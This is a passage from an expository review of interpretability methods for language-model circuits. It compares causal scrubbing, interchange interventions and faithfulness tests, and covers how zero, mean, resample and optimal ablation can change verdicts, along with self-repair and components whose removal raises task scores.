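A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better. Circuit size replaces a minimality test. In Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to both values on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is".

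The new completeness test is much easier to run than the old one because it corresponds to a single choice of K, the whole circuit, but it is also easier to pass. The toy circuit of A and D omits B, and the 2022 criterion detects the omission when K is A. Under the 2026 formula, the researcher ablates A and D together. Without D the network can't answer at all, so completeness is 0, a perfect score. Any circuit that contains a bottleneck passes this way. Transformers have few strict bottlenecks, since every part can write directly to the residual stream, but a circuit that includes the last few steps of a computation could still score too well for the same reason.

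Other researchers define a circuit as a subset of the network's connections, of which GPT-2 small has 32,491. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) replaced the activation on every connection outside the circuit with its value on a paired sentence, such as "The key on the cabinet" for "The keys on the cabinet". They set 0% faithfulness at the network's score on the paired sentences, which call for the opposite verb. A circuit with 0% faithfulness therefore gives the wrong verb a higher probability, whereas in the neuron-level work it does no better than a network whose candidate parts carry no information about the input. They also found that a circuit can share most of its parts with a known circuit and still have low faithfulness.

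### The three families compared

| | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Circuit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the explanation must specify | Variables, their connections and the matching parts | The same, plus the output for every combination of values | A list of parts or connections |
| Predicted effect | No change | Change or no change, depending on the swap | No change when the complement is ablated; for completeness, equal falls in circuit and network (2022) or a total loss (2026) |
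| Number of swaps per run | All that the explanation permits | One or several | The whole complement at once |
| Final comparison | Average loss, scrubbed against intact | Output of network against output of causal model, swap by swap | Average task score, circuit against network |

The requirement in the second column can be a burden. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that researchers usually must write down the entire causal model before starting, even though interchange intervention accuracy uses only that model's output.

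Causal scrubbing needs the causal model's values on ordinary inputs to decide which activations are interchangeable. Geiger and colleagues observe that it never intervenes on the causal model. They therefore group it with ablation and circuit tests, as a check on whether a behaviour persists when an intervention is turned on, and they argue that ablation can reveal whether a network uses a concept but not how. This slightly understates what causal scrubbing can do, since it can detect a false claim about what A and B each do, as it did with the score of 29%. But it can detect only errors that make the explanation permit a harmful swap.

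Comparing swap by swap is stricter than comparing averages, because in an average an improvement on one input can offset damage on another. Causal scrubbing is the strictest of the three methods in the number of swaps it makes. It keeps a separate copy of each part for every route to the output, so an early part can send one input's activation to one later part and a different input's activation to another. A plain interchange intervention gives all later parts the same activation.

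### Cases where the verdicts differ

Suppose someone claims that, in the toy network, A and B each pass all three numbers on to D, and that D works out the answer from A's copy and ignores B's. This is false, because A and B each check only one number. But when causal scrubbing tests this claim, it can replace the activation of A or B only with one from an input that has the same three numbers. These replacements don't affect the loss, so the loss recovered is 100%.

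An interchange intervention reveals the error. With (8, 0, 4) as the base and (1, 6, 2) as the source for A, the explanation predicts a yes, because A's copy now contains a 6. The network outputs no, because A detects that 1 is too small and B detects that 0 is too small. Over random pairs, the interchange intervention accuracy is 80.8%. Causal scrubbing could not test the explanation adequately because it said too little about A and B. Its mistake about D shows only when A and B disagree in a way that no ordinary input produces.

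Causal scrubbing can also reject an explanation that interchange interventions accept. Suppose five identical parts of a network each check whether a digit lies between 4 and 7, and the output follows the majority. A false explanation says that two parts check only whether the digit is at least 4, two check only whether it is at most 7, and one checks both, and that the output is yes only if at least four parts vote yes. If a researcher swaps one part at a time, neither the network's output nor the explanation's prediction ever changes, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100%. Causal scrubbing swaps all five parts together. When the right answer is yes, it may give the first two parts a 9 and the next two a 1, because the explanation treats these swaps as harmless. Those four parts then vote no, and the network's output is wrong. Across all cases where the right answer is yes, the scrubbed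 network is wrong 19.4% of the time.

The verdict was lenient here because the swaps were made one at a time. Early interchange tests worked this way, but the definition that Geiger and colleagues now use allows several sources at once. Copying the first two parts' activations from a run on the digit 1 into a run on the digit 5 refutes the explanation. The explanation then counts three votes and predicts no, while the network has a majority of three and answers yes.

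## Does the verdict depend on how parts are ablated?

Replacing a part's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input can give opposite verdicts on the same explanation. Each seems like a fair test, because all three replacements should be harmless if the part is irrelevant. An interchange intervention leaves little doubt about what to put in place of an activation, because the explanation's prediction depends on the source input.

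### Redwood's objections to zero and mean ablation

Redwood Research built causal scrubbing on resample ablation partly because zero and mean ablation can put a network into a state that no input produces. Suppose a part's activations are pairs of numbers that lie around a ring. Their mean is the centre of the ring, where none of them falls. Training adjusted the later parts to handle points on the ring, so their response to the centre is arbitrary. The network may then do better or worse than the loss of information alone would explain.

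Whether mean ablation makes an irrelevant part look useful or harmful can depend on the data. Redwood's example is a network that estimates a quantity and happens to give higher estimates whenever a certain part is at its mean. Suppose the part is irrelevant to the inputs under study. If the network's estimates for those inputs tend to be too high, mean ablation increases its errors and the part looks useful. If the estimates tend to be too low, mean ablation improves them and the part looks harmful.

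The third objection is that a constant removes variation that later parts may depend on. Redwood imagines a network trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts during training so that the network does not rely on any one of them. The network normally computes its answer from two of its three modules, M1 and M2. When dropout sets M2 to zero, the network uses M3 instead and does almost as well. Zero ablation of M2 has the same effect, so M2 appears irrelevant. Mean ablation does the same if M2's average is zero. Resample ablation gives M2 a plausible value from a different input, the network uses that value, and performance falls.

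Mean and resample ablation give different verdicts on the faulty version of the toy network, in which C forces the answer to no whenever the third number is 9. If all digits are equally common, the network gets 91.6% of its answers right. Mean ablation holds C at 4.5, so C never forces a no and the task score rises to 100%. Resample ablation sets C to 9 one time in ten, as often as before, and the task score stays at 91.6%. C therefore looks harmful under mean ablation but irrelevant under resample ablation. Resampling still changes the answer on 15.1% of inputs, but the errors it introduces are exactly as common as those it removes. Comparing only average scores would miss these changes, so resampling doesn't guarantee a strict test.

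Not everyone accepts Redwood's preference. Li and Subramani used zero ablation in their main experiments, although they call zero an arbitrary value, and then repeated the experiments with mean ablation. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation against all three objections.

### Optimal ablation

Resampling can also give the rest of the network false information, as when C's activation comes from an input whose third number is 9. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, the loss of true information about the current input. A test of whether a part matters should measure only deletion, but ordinary ablations measure both together.

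Their remedy is to replace the activation with whichever constant does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the network's output with the part set to a and the intact network's output

The loss here measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's, not how well the ablated network does the task. No formula gives a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

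Damage is the share of inputs on which the ablated and intact networks give different answers. Holding C at any constant from 0 to 8 causes 8.4% damage, because the network no longer outputs no when the third number is 9. Holding C at 9 causes 75.6%, because the network then always outputs no. Resampling sets C to each of the ten digits equally often, so its damage is the average of the ten figures, 15.1%. Optimal ablation uses one of the constants from 0 to 8 and causes 8.4%. The extra 6.7 points under resampling come from spoofing.

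The general proof has the same form. Li and Janson consider every ablation whose replacement value is independent of the current input, which includes zero, mean and resample ablation. The damage from such an ablation is the average damage from the constants it might insert, so it can't be lower than the damage from the least harmful constant. Optimal ablation inserts that constant and therefore does the least damage of these methods, and any extra damage from another method is due to spoofing.

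In GPT-2 small, the extra damage was most of the total. Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP blocks one at a time on the name task. For the median part, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 33.0% as much as mean ablation and 17.7% as much as resample ablation. With 1,000 connections left intact, the best circuit they found under optimal ablation had 62% less damage than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resample ablation.

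The hand-built circuit for the name task also looked better under optimal ablation. Under other methods, automated searches found circuits with fewer connections and 84–85% less damage than the hand-built one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of equal size had only 29% less damage. Li and Janson count this in their method's favour, because the researchers who built the circuit by hand had studied the mechanism closely and had probably found the important parts.

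Optimal ablation deals with spoofing, but it doesn't answer Redwood's third objection. It measures how well the network could do without a part, which isn't always the same as how much the network uses that part. In Redwood's example with three modules, zero is one of the available constants, so the optimal constant must do at least as well as zero. M2 would again look irrelevant, even though the network normally relies on it.

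### The same circuit under different tests

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much such choices matter for published circuits. They list six choices in an ablation test: how finely to divide the network, whether to overwrite parts or the connections between them, what value to insert, whether to treat token positions separately, whether to destroy a signal or restore it, and whether to do so in the circuit or in the rest of the network. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination.

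Their main case is the 26-head circuit for the name task. Wang and colleagues had specified which connections between heads belong to the circuit, but they tested it by ablating whole heads. This left every connection among the 26 heads intact, including those that the explanation omits, such as the ones from the previous-token heads to the name movers. The original test gave 87%. Miller and colleagues ran a version that matched the published explanation most closely, ablating the omitted connections too and keeping the token positions that the circuit specifies. The average rose to nearly 150%. The isolated circuit then favoured the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 small does, which counts against the claim that the circuit explains GPT-2 small.

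| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Rises |
| Insert resampled values instead of means | Falls, though not significantly when connections are ablated |
| Ablate at all token positions instead of separating them | Falls |
| Compute the means from more sentences | Rises |
| Use only sentences that mention the repeated name first | Higher than for the opposite order |
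| Take a percentage for each sentence, then average | Rises |

The last row concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the intact network has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the network's gives 98%. Taking each sentence separately gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. Wang and colleagues had divided the averages. On some single sentences, the circuit scored above 10,000%, which can happen when the network barely prefers either name and the denominator is close to zero. Even the scores for the middle half of the sentences covered a range of up to 50 percentage points, so outliers were only part of the problem. Miller and colleagues therefore concluded that the circuit matches the network on average but not on many individual sentences.

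Two other circuits were just as sensitive. One, in a small four-layer model, completes the documentation of a Python function. The original test ignored the token positions specified in the circuit, and the score dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues took them into account. The model apparently does some of the computation at positions that the explanation leaves out.

The other circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Mean ablation of the entire network gives about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing. Resampling uses activations from an athlete in a different sport, which pushes the network towards a particular wrong answer. Both the fully ablated network and the isolated circuit then score 0%. This doesn't refute the original claim, which concerned only where the network recalls the fact. The circuit's low score reflects the insertion of a wrong answer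 as well as any fault in the circuit.

To find out whether one of the methods is correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights a compiler had written from a known program. One transformer computes, at every position in a string, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every string. Resampling therefore leaves this information intact, and a circuit without the connection passes, but zero ablation destroys the information, so a circuit must include the connection to pass.

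An earlier study graded three automated search methods against the circuit required under zero ablation, although all three used resampling. They appeared to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit required under resampling and had all three ablate connections, each method recovered the circuit perfectly. The correct circuit therefore depended on the ablation, even though the program was fully known. The same is true of the name task. As Miller and colleagues write, "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." A circuit tested with zero ablation must include whatever makes the network output a name at all. When ablated parts are instead set to their means over similar sentences, those means supply that information, and the circuit only has to choose between names.

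This makes some of the disagreement harmless, because two tests may be measuring different tasks. But not all of it can be justified this way. If an explanation specifies connections and token positions, the test should use them, and the definition of a task doesn't determine how many sentences to average when computing a mean.

Later work has mostly responded by fixing the procedure within each comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tests all its circuits with mean ablation, including those made of connections. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that search for circuits, addresses circuit size and scores above 100%. It measures faithfulness f at many sizes, with k as the share of the network's connections in the circuit, and reports two numbers:

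circuit performance ratio = area under f(k), from k = 0 to 1

circuit–model distance = area between f(k) and 1

A method whose circuits score 150% at every size gets a ratio of 1.5, which is better than the 1 for a perfect match, but a distance of 0.5, which is worse than the ideal of 0. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition that used the benchmark, recommends the ratio for finding circuits that perform well and the distance for explaining what the network does, whether good or bad.

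These conventions make comparisons fairer but don't remove the sensitivity. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tested its circuits with activations from altered prompts, then retested some of them with mean activations. Under mean ablation, its circuits for the Python task had an accuracy of zero in two recent language models and 0.92 in a third. The sensitivity seemed to grow with the number of ablated connections. This is a problem for small circuits, which researchers most want, because testing them means ablating nearly everything else.

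### Self-repair

Ablating one part can also change what the others do. In the name task, the backup name movers take over when the name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible, since it trains a network to cope with missing parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout.

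One study compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit of the network's preferred token, which can be calculated because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect, measured by ablation, also includes everything that changes downstream. The total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

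A later attention layer partly made up for the loss by contributing more than before, and late MLP blocks, which normally lower the preferred token's logit, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads and on ordinary text, using several families of models. Their measure is

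self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The difference, 0.3, is the self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

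Some of this compensation occurs even if no other head or MLP block changes its output. Before a transformer computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division leaves every remaining contribution slightly larger. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, of which the head supplies 0.5, and ablation makes the other contributions grow by 2%. They rise from 14.5 to 14.79, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

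The size of this repair depends on the replacement value. Rushing and Nanda studied one head in a small model, on the tokens where it contributed most. Ablating the head enlarged the remaining contributions on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could raise the correct token's logit even where that head had been supporting the token. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation fixed.

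In a second mechanism, later neurons partly cancel an earlier part's output. Suppose one part adds x to a logit and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7x. Ablating the first part also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. It isn't obvious whether the first part's importance is x, its direct contribution, or 0.3x, the net effect of having it.

Self-repair can therefore make a part look dispensable even when the intact network relies on it. A claim that the name movers are irrelevant would pass an ablation test, because the test measures how the network performs without them, while the claim is about the intact network. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a small ablation effect that a part is unimportant, and they suggest that more important parts may be more robust to ablation.

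Rushing and Nanda are less worried about searches for circuits, which only require deciding whether a part belongs. A few parts matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after partial repair. Borderline parts are at greater risk of being missed, as are parts used in narrow tasks where repair is nearly complete, such as the name task.

Ablating parts together can expose backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks the heads of GPT-2 small by the effect of ablating each one when other heads are ablated too. Ablating a backup head has a larger effect when the heads it backs up are also ablated. Each ranking's score is the probability that it places a true backup head above a head that isn't one, so guessing would score 0.5. Ablating heads one at a time scored between 0.603 and 0.753, depending on whether the replacement was zero, a mean, a resampled value or random noise.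 The conditional ranking scored between 0.941 and 0.974. For finding backup heads, what else was ablated mattered more than the replacement value.

### A common scale for ablations

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation, which Rushing and Nanda thought unlikely, and that some of the apparent noise comes from the ablations. Ahmad and colleagues show that an ablation, which is supposed to remove a signal, usually weakens, reverses or exaggerates it by an amount the researcher didn't choose.

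Their main experiments ask four language models whether a statement is true. The statements come in pairs that differ only in one detail, which makes one of them true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons carry just over half of the effect on the verdict. For any such neuron, let a be its activation on the prompt under test and a′ its activation on the partner prompt. Let m be the midpoint of the two, and let Δ = a′ − a. If a researcher overwrites the activation with v, the strength of the remaining signal is

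λ(v) = 2(m − v) ÷ Δ

The neuron has its normal activation at λ = 1. At λ = −1 it has its partner's activation, so it signals the opposite verdict at full strength. The midpoint, λ = 0, is the only value at which it favours neither verdict.

In one pair of prompts, the activations are 4 and 0. For the first prompt, m is 2 and Δ is −4, so zero ablation gives 2 × 2 ÷ (−4) = −1, which reverses the signal completely. In a second pair, with activations 6 and 4, m is 5 and Δ is −2 for the first prompt, so zero ablation gives 2 × 5 ÷ (−2) = −5. The table also includes the partner prompts and mean ablation, which replaces each activation with the average of all four, 3.5.

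| Activation on the prompt | Activation on its partner | λ under zero ablation | λ under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | −1 | +0.75 |
| 0 | 4 | +1 | −0.75 |
| 6 | 4 | −5 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | +5 | +1.5 |

In the second row, zero ablation changes nothing because the activation was already zero. In the fourth, it makes the original signal five times as strong. Mean ablation is neutral on average, but not for any of the four prompts. The problem is worst for pairs whose activations are close together, because the same displacement is larger relative to a small Δ. In the real data, mean ablation reached strengths as large as 5.1 in absolute value. Resampling from the same set of statements tends to give a strength near +1 if the other statement has the same truth value and near −1 if it has the opposite one.

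Ahmad and colleagues then set the signal to chosen strengths and measured what later parts of the network did. They looked at single neurons and at other single directions in the space of activations. To measure how much a later direction r supports the correct verdict, they replaced its activation with the one from the partner prompt and recorded how far the verdict weakened. Between λ = −1 and λ = 1, this contribution follows a nearly straight line:

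E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the direction's contribution when the earlier neurons give no signal, and γ is how strongly the direction responds to their signal. A direction with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it works against the signal. One neuron in Google's Gemma 2 model has an own contribution of −0.33 on true statements and a γ of −0.73. In the intact network (λ = 1), it therefore contributes −1.06, which opposes the correct verdict. It contributes −0.33 when the signal is removed and +0.40 when the signal is reversed.

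According to Ahmad and colleagues, this neuron was already opposing the signal before the ablation, and its contribution rose by 0.73 because its opposition shrank along with the signal. Their central claim is that the compensation is a fixed response, which the ablation reveals. Someone who compared only the intact and ablated networks might conclude that the neuron had started compensating after the ablation. Ahmad and colleagues also found that the size of γ tends to be larger where a direction's input weights align with the earlier neuron's output weights, which suggests that γ reflects how the network is built.

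Of the 81 directions that the signal could reach across the four models, 68 responded reliably. Of those, 52 were counterweights and 16 strengthened the signal. As a further test, Ahmad and colleagues manipulated two name movers in GPT-2 small and measured the ten later heads of the known circuit. Seven followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five of them were backup name movers. The strongest response by far came from one of the negative name movers, the heads that push against the right name. Two other backup name movers hardly responded.

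The evidence for a straight-line response is weaker than the evidence for a steady one. Lines fitted at strengths of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variance at the intermediate strengths of ½ and −½, depending on the model, but a slightly curved line predicted those points better. Beyond full reversal, the response levels off and the law fails. Ordinary ablations often go past that point. When Ahmad and colleagues placed mean ablation of the two name-mover heads on the scale, 40% of the sentence pairs fell outside the valid range for one head and 8% for the other.

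Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to layer normalisation, far less than the roughly 30% in Rushing and Nanda's earlier work. The two figures could both be right, because swapping in a partner's activation need not shrink the residual stream the way deleting a head does. The new law therefore applies to a somewhat different experiment from the ones that first revealed self-repair.

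The two accounts of self-repair on the name task explain the intact network differently. In Wang and colleagues' account, the backup name movers take over the copying only when the name movers are gone. In the newer account, most of the backups tested are already responding to the name movers. Both accounts predict that ablating the name movers will do little harm, so that result doesn't distinguish them, but setting the signal to several strengths does. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule out true backups, like M3 in Redwood's example, which stays idle until M2 is switched off. Such a module would not follow the law.

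## What does it mean when removing parts raises the task score?

Ablating the parts that an explanation leaves out sometimes raises the task score, though one might expect the score to stay the same if the explanation is correct. In the faulty version of the toy network, ablating C raised the score because C's only effect was to force wrong answers. C is a harmful component, a part whose normal activity lowers the task score on the inputs tested. Language models also have harmful components, which makes the task score a poor measure of whether an explanation is correct.

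### Language models that do better with fewer heads

In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for attention heads whose removal improves a model at a given task. They used three language models, each with about 3 billion parameters and 576 to 672 heads. The four tasks were arithmetic, writing short programs (MBPP), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and answering yes-or-no questions (BoolQ).

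They zero-ablated every head by itself and kept the ten whose removal helped most. They then tried all 165 pairs and trios of those ten and chose the best set of one, two or three heads. Only then did they measure accuracy on a second set of questions, which had played no part in the choice. It rose in all twelve cases:

| Task | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70.4% → 83.5% | 89.5% → 90.9% | 68.0% → 74.3% |
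| MBPP | 50.4% → 52.0% | 60.4% → 62.2% | 47.8% → 53.0% |
| HellaSwag | 75.8% → 77.1% | 75.0% → 76.7% | 71.6% → 73.8% |
| BoolQ | 82.6% → 84.9% | 80.2% → 82.4% | 78.7% → 81.3% |

SmolLM3, which ran with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, solved 131 more of the 1,000 arithmetic problems. Some of the other gains are small, such as the same model's 8 additional correct programs out of 500 on MBPP. But all twelve scores rose, which would be very unlikely if the removals had made no real difference. It is less clear whether a different sample of questions would have led to the same heads. Because the heads were set to zero, part of a gain could come from the inserted zeros instead of the lost information.

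Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, found similar gains in StarCoder2, a family of code-completion models. They trained a classifier to predict from a model's attention patterns whether its next token would be correct, then zero-ablated the heads that most influenced the classifier's predictions. The largest gain was in predicting the end of a line, where the 15-billion-parameter model made up to 271 more correct predictions out of 2,000, an increase of 13.6 percentage points. As they ablated more heads, accuracy collapsed to zero, which took between 100 and 400 heads in the two smaller models. Ablating heads at random caused only a gradual decline.

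The 13.6% probably overstates the benefit for ordinary use, because Katzy and colleagues chose the 2,000 cases so that the intact model was right on exactly half. Suppose an ablation corrects 30% of a model's wrong answers and spoils 5% of its right ones. On a balanced sample, accuracy rises by 12.5 percentage points. If the model is right 90% of the time in ordinary use, the same ablation corrects 3% of all answers and spoils 4.5%, so accuracy falls.

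Katzy and colleagues suspect that several circuits compete to produce the answer. Removing a few heads would end the competition, while removing many would disable the last working circuit. They present this as a guess that needs more research.

### Why training leaves harmful parts in place

Training reduces a network's average loss over all the training data, so it can keep a part that does harm on one task if that part is useful on another. Nguyen and colleagues show this with a small attention model that learns two tasks at once.

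In task A, the model receives two random signals, U and V, each either +1 or −1. The right answer is a multiple of V, so the model should ignore U. In task B, it receives U and a third signal, W, and the right answer is aU plus a multiple of W. The model can learn the correct weights for V and W without any conflict. But it has to use the same weight w for U in both tasks, which leaves these average squared errors:

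error on task A = w²

error on task B = (w − a)²

The sum is smallest at w = a/2. With a = 2, the best weight is 1, and the error on each task is 1. Removing U's contribution sets w to 0, which lowers the error on task A from 1 to 0 but raises the error on task B from 1 to 4. Anyone who tested the model only on task A would conclude that U is harmful, even though training found the best compromise between the two tasks.

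An ablation can have this effect only if U's contribution is in a part that a researcher can remove. The best compromise fixes only the total weight on U, which the model's three heads could share in any proportion. Nguyen and colleagues proved that training from small random weights puts almost all of a signal's weight into a single head, and that each head is equally likely to receive it. The head that carries U therefore carries neither V nor W with probability ⅔ × ⅔, or 4/9. If it also carried V, removing it could increase the error on task A, for example from 1 to 9 if the right answer is 3V.

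The conflict arises because the model can't adjust its weight on U to the task. But a language model can often tell the task from the prompt, so it could learn to use a feature only where it helps. The theory shows that harmful components can remain after successful training, but Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that it explains the gains in their three language models.

### The heads that push against the right name

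Researchers understand two harmful components of GPT-2 small in some detail. These are the negative name movers, attention heads that lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues noticed them because removing their direct effect on the output greatly increased the logit difference. They speculated that the heads help the model hedge, since a confident mistake incurs a large loss.

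*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these heads on ordinary web text and found that it mostly corrects a tendency to repeat earlier words. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more probable. The paper calls this copy suppression.

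To see how much of the head's behaviour this explains, they removed everything the head does except attending to words that the model is about to repeat and lowering their logits. They then measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from those of the intact model, and compared this with the effect of ablating the head's whole direct contribution to the output:

share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains ÷ change when the whole contribution is ablated)

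The result was 76.9%.

On web text, the head reduces the model's average loss. But on the name task, the correct answer repeats an earlier word. The name movers predict "Mary", and the head suppresses that prediction because "Mary" occurs earlier in the sentence. Whether the head is harmful therefore depends on the inputs. This resembles the conflict between tasks A and B, except that the head responds to what earlier layers predict, whereas the weight on U is the same for every input.

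Copy suppression also accounts for some of the self-repair on the name task. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the negative name movers have less to suppress, so they lower the logit difference less. According to McDougall and colleagues, the two negative heads contribute 39% of the self-repair.

### A perfect score for an incomplete explanation

Suppose three parts of a network, P, Q and R, contribute +3, +1 and −1 to the logit difference on every sentence, so the network's logit difference is 3. Suppose also that ablating a part reduces its contribution to zero. Resample ablation can do this in the name task, because a head that pushes against "Tom" does not affect the choice between "Mary" and "John".

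| Parts left intact | Logit difference | Share of the network's score |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R | 3 | 100% |
| P | 3 | 100% |
| P and Q | 4 | 133% |
| P and R | 2 | 67% |

An explanation that includes only P gets a perfect score, although it omits two parts that affect the output. Adding Q makes the explanation more complete, with only one such part missing, but raises the score to 133%, which looks wrong.

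Comparing outputs input by input doesn't reveal the first explanation's mistake, because P alone gives a logit difference of 3 on every sentence, as the full network does. The comparison would help if Q and R varied between sentences and cancelled only on average. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, a reader suggested favouring explanations whose outputs stay close to the intact network's. One of the authors replied with the example of a network that computes sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x). An explanation that includes only the first term predicts every output correctly but leaves out two-thirds of the network.

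The completeness test from 2022 also fails here, because ablating P in both the circuit and the network leaves each with a logit difference of 0 (1 − 1 in the network).

Ablating the omitted parts one at a time reveals the mistake. If P did everything, ablating Q or R would make no difference. But ablating Q lowers the logit difference to 2, and ablating R raises it to 4. The usual circuit test misses this because it ablates all the omitted parts at once. If two omitted parts could replace each other, a researcher would also have to ablate the omitted parts in pairs.

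Similarly, Wang and colleagues' naive circuit came closer to the network's score than the 26-head circuit did, although it omits both the backup name movers and the negative name movers. The completeness test could reveal these omissions because ablating the name movers makes the backups contribute more and the negative heads suppress less, so the effects of omitting them no longer cancel out.

Redwood Research cites the negative name movers as a case in which causal scrubbing may accept an incomplete explanation. A network may use a rule of thumb that doesn't always apply, such as copying an earlier name, along with other parts that suppress it. On inputs where the rule gives the right answer, those other parts only reduce performance. An explanation that ignores them makes the rule look more effective than it is in the intact network, and the extra performance can hide the absence of other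 useful parts, as omitting R hides the omission of Q in the example.

### Why a network does well, and what it does

Whether an explanation needs to include R depends on what it is supposed to explain. P and Q are enough to explain why the network prefers the right name, since R only reduces that preference. But they don't explain why the logit difference is 3, because together they would produce 4. An explanation of what the network does with these sentences also has to include R.

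*MIB* notes that researchers have used "faithfulness" for both purposes and sometimes mixed them, for example by searching for every influential part and then giving higher scores to circuits that perform better. McDougall and colleagues warn that searching only for helpful parts won't produce a faithful explanation. Hanna and colleagues therefore selected connections by the absolute size of their effect, whether it helped or harmed. They point out that many circuits can reach a given faithfulness score, but few should be both faithful and complete.

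Causal scrubbing usually addresses the first question, because it explains an average loss. Redwood Research prefers this to matching every output, since some outputs may be noise that doesn't need explaining. But causal scrubbing can explain any average, and a co-author suggested choosing a different quantity when the question is what function the network computes. For the sine network, this could be the average distance between the network's output and sin(x).

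An explanation of how a model succeeds at one task can also lead to wrong predictions on other inputs. Someone who knew only about the name movers would expect GPT-2 small to copy earlier words more readily than it does. They would overestimate the model's confidence in the right answer on the name task. They would also overestimate the probability of another "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess", where the right continuation is "passwords".

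### When the test itself raises the score

A score can exceed 100% even when the ablation removed nothing harmful. Redwood Research describes a guessing game in which the swaps supply the right answers. A network receives a number and must output the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network cannot compute. It may instead output "I don't know", which scores 0. Half the rounds are easy and half are hard.

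| | Points if right | Points if wrong | Network's strategy | Average for the intact network | Average after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | −1 | Guess | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Hard | 10 | −20 | "I don't know" | 0 | 5 |

According to a false explanation, the network guesses in easy rounds but outputs the right answer in hard ones. Causal scrubbing can then swap any two inputs for which the explanation predicts the same output. Suppose the right answer in a hard round is 1. Half the time, causal scrubbing replaces the input with an easy one on which the network guesses 1, so the scrubbed network outputs 1 and earns 10 points. The other half of the time, it draws another hard input, so the network outputs "I don't know" and earns 0. The average score in hard rounds is therefore 5.

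In easy rounds, half of the guesses turn into "I don't know", so the average for those rounds falls to 0.25. Over all rounds, the scrubbed network averages 2.63 points, more than ten times the intact network's 0.25. The network has no harmful component that explains this gain. Its caution in hard rounds was the best strategy available to it. The score rose because the explanation brought in information that the network never had.

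An explanation can also inflate the score by treating related errors as independent. Suppose the same random error, +1 or −1, enters the output through two parts of a network. The total error is then always +2 or −2, and the average squared error is 4. If the explanation allows the algorithm to resample the two parts separately, their errors cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. The scrubbed network does better than the real one because the explanation leaves out a correlation. As with R, this improvement can offset the harm from leaving out a useful part.

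### Penalising distance from 100%

One response is to count a score above 100% as an error, just like a score below it. Hanna and Mueller (2024) interpreted their own results this way in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They measured how strongly a small language model prefers one continuation to another after an ambiguous opening such as "After the politician signed the bill". Here, a comma fits the reading in which the politician signed the bill, while "was" fits the reading in which "the bill" begins a new clause.

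For sentences of this kind, Hanna and Mueller found a circuit of 65 features, which are patterns that a separate network had learned to pick out from the model's activations. The circuit's faithfulness score was 348%. A second circuit, for another kind of ambiguous sentence, scored 20%. They took both scores as evidence that they had missed important features, and they didn't claim to have found the full mechanism. Getting close to 100% would have required many hundreds of features.

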